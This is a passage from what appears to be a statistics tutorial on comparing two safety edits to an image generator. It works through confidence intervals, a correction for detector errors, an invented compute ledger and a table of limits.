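| Unsafe images, estimated from the raters' labels | 3.6% | 7.6% | 4.0 points | Does the difference survive the detector's mistakes? |

The interval from 1.9 to 6.7 points comes from the ten edited models. The standard errors of the two means are 0.38 and 0.89 points, which combine to √(0.38² + 0.89²), or 0.97. The t-multiplier is 2.51 when the two spreads are allowed to differ, so the half-width is 2.4 points. If the team had treated all 10,000 images as independent, the interval would have run from about 3.3 to 5.3, less than half as wide, and would have described only these ten models.

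To cover other prompts, the team also needs to know how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the standard deviation is 13 points. Dividing by √200 gives 0.92, and combining this with 0.97 gives a standard error of 1.34 points. (This counts the noise between images twice, so the interval is slightly too wide.)

All five of A's counts are below all five of B's, so the p-value is 0.008, the minimum for five edits of each method.

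For the last row of the table, the raters found 160 unsafe images among A's 210 flagged ones, and 4 among the 1,000 unflagged ones they saw. At that rate, A's 4,790 unflagged images would include about 19 unsafe ones, for a total of about 179 in 5,000. For B, the raters found 351 unsafe images among the 425 flagged and 6 among 1,000 unflagged, so the same calculation gives about 378 in 5,000.

| Compute ledger (invented) | Calculation | GPU-hours | Question it answers |
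|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One RTX 3090, 24 GB, 9 GB peak use, 16-bit | | What would another team need? |
| Software | PyTorch, Diffusers and driver versions in a released file | | Could another team get the same images? |
| Final edits, method A | 5 × 0.5 hours | 2.5 | How much does A cost to apply? |
| Final edits, method B | 5 × 1.7 hours | 8.5 | How much does B cost to apply? |
| Tuning | 8 edits of each method, 3,200 images | 19.9 | How much work came before the final runs? |
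| Test images | 11,000 × 2.6 seconds | 7.9 | How much does the evaluation cost? |
| Detector | All images | 0.3 | Is scoring a significant cost? |
| Failed and repeated runs | One crashed edit, 1,000 regenerated images | 1.8 | What did the team run and not use? |
| Total | | 40.9 | How much should another team budget? |
| Energy | 12.3 kilowatt-hours, logged at the card | | How much electricity did the card use? |

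Tuning took almost half of the total. Both methods got eight settings, but B's tuning edits used 13.6 GPU-hours and A's used 4.0. Someone who prefers to equalise time could use these figures from the ledger to argue that A should have had about 27 settings. The figures don't establish which kind of equality is fairer, but more tuning could only have helped A, which already did better.

| Limits (invented) | Question it answers |
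|---|---|
| We tested one original model, and the ranking may differ on others. | How far does the claim reach? |
| If one edit in 20 goes badly wrong, five edits will miss the problem 77% of the time. | Could either method fail rarely but seriously? |
| The difference meets our 2-point rule, but the interval extends down to 1.9, so the true difference could be slightly smaller than 2. | Is the difference large enough to matter? |
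| Four missed images in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with anything from 5 to 49 misses among A's unflagged images. | How uncertain is the correction for detector errors? |
| Nobody searched for prompts or noise that bring nudity back. Under such a search both rates could be higher, and the order could change. | Does the result cover a determined user? |
| We did not measure what either edit does to other images. | Did safety come at the expense of quality? |
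| Most of B's extra flags came from beach scenes. We noticed this after the test, so it needs new prompts to confirm it. | Which findings are exploratory? |

The team should also release one row of data per test image, listing the model, edit seed, prompt, generation seed, detector score and any rater labels. Readers can then use those 11,000 rows to redo the analysis without a graphics card, for example with a cutoff of 0.45 or with the regenerated images excluded.
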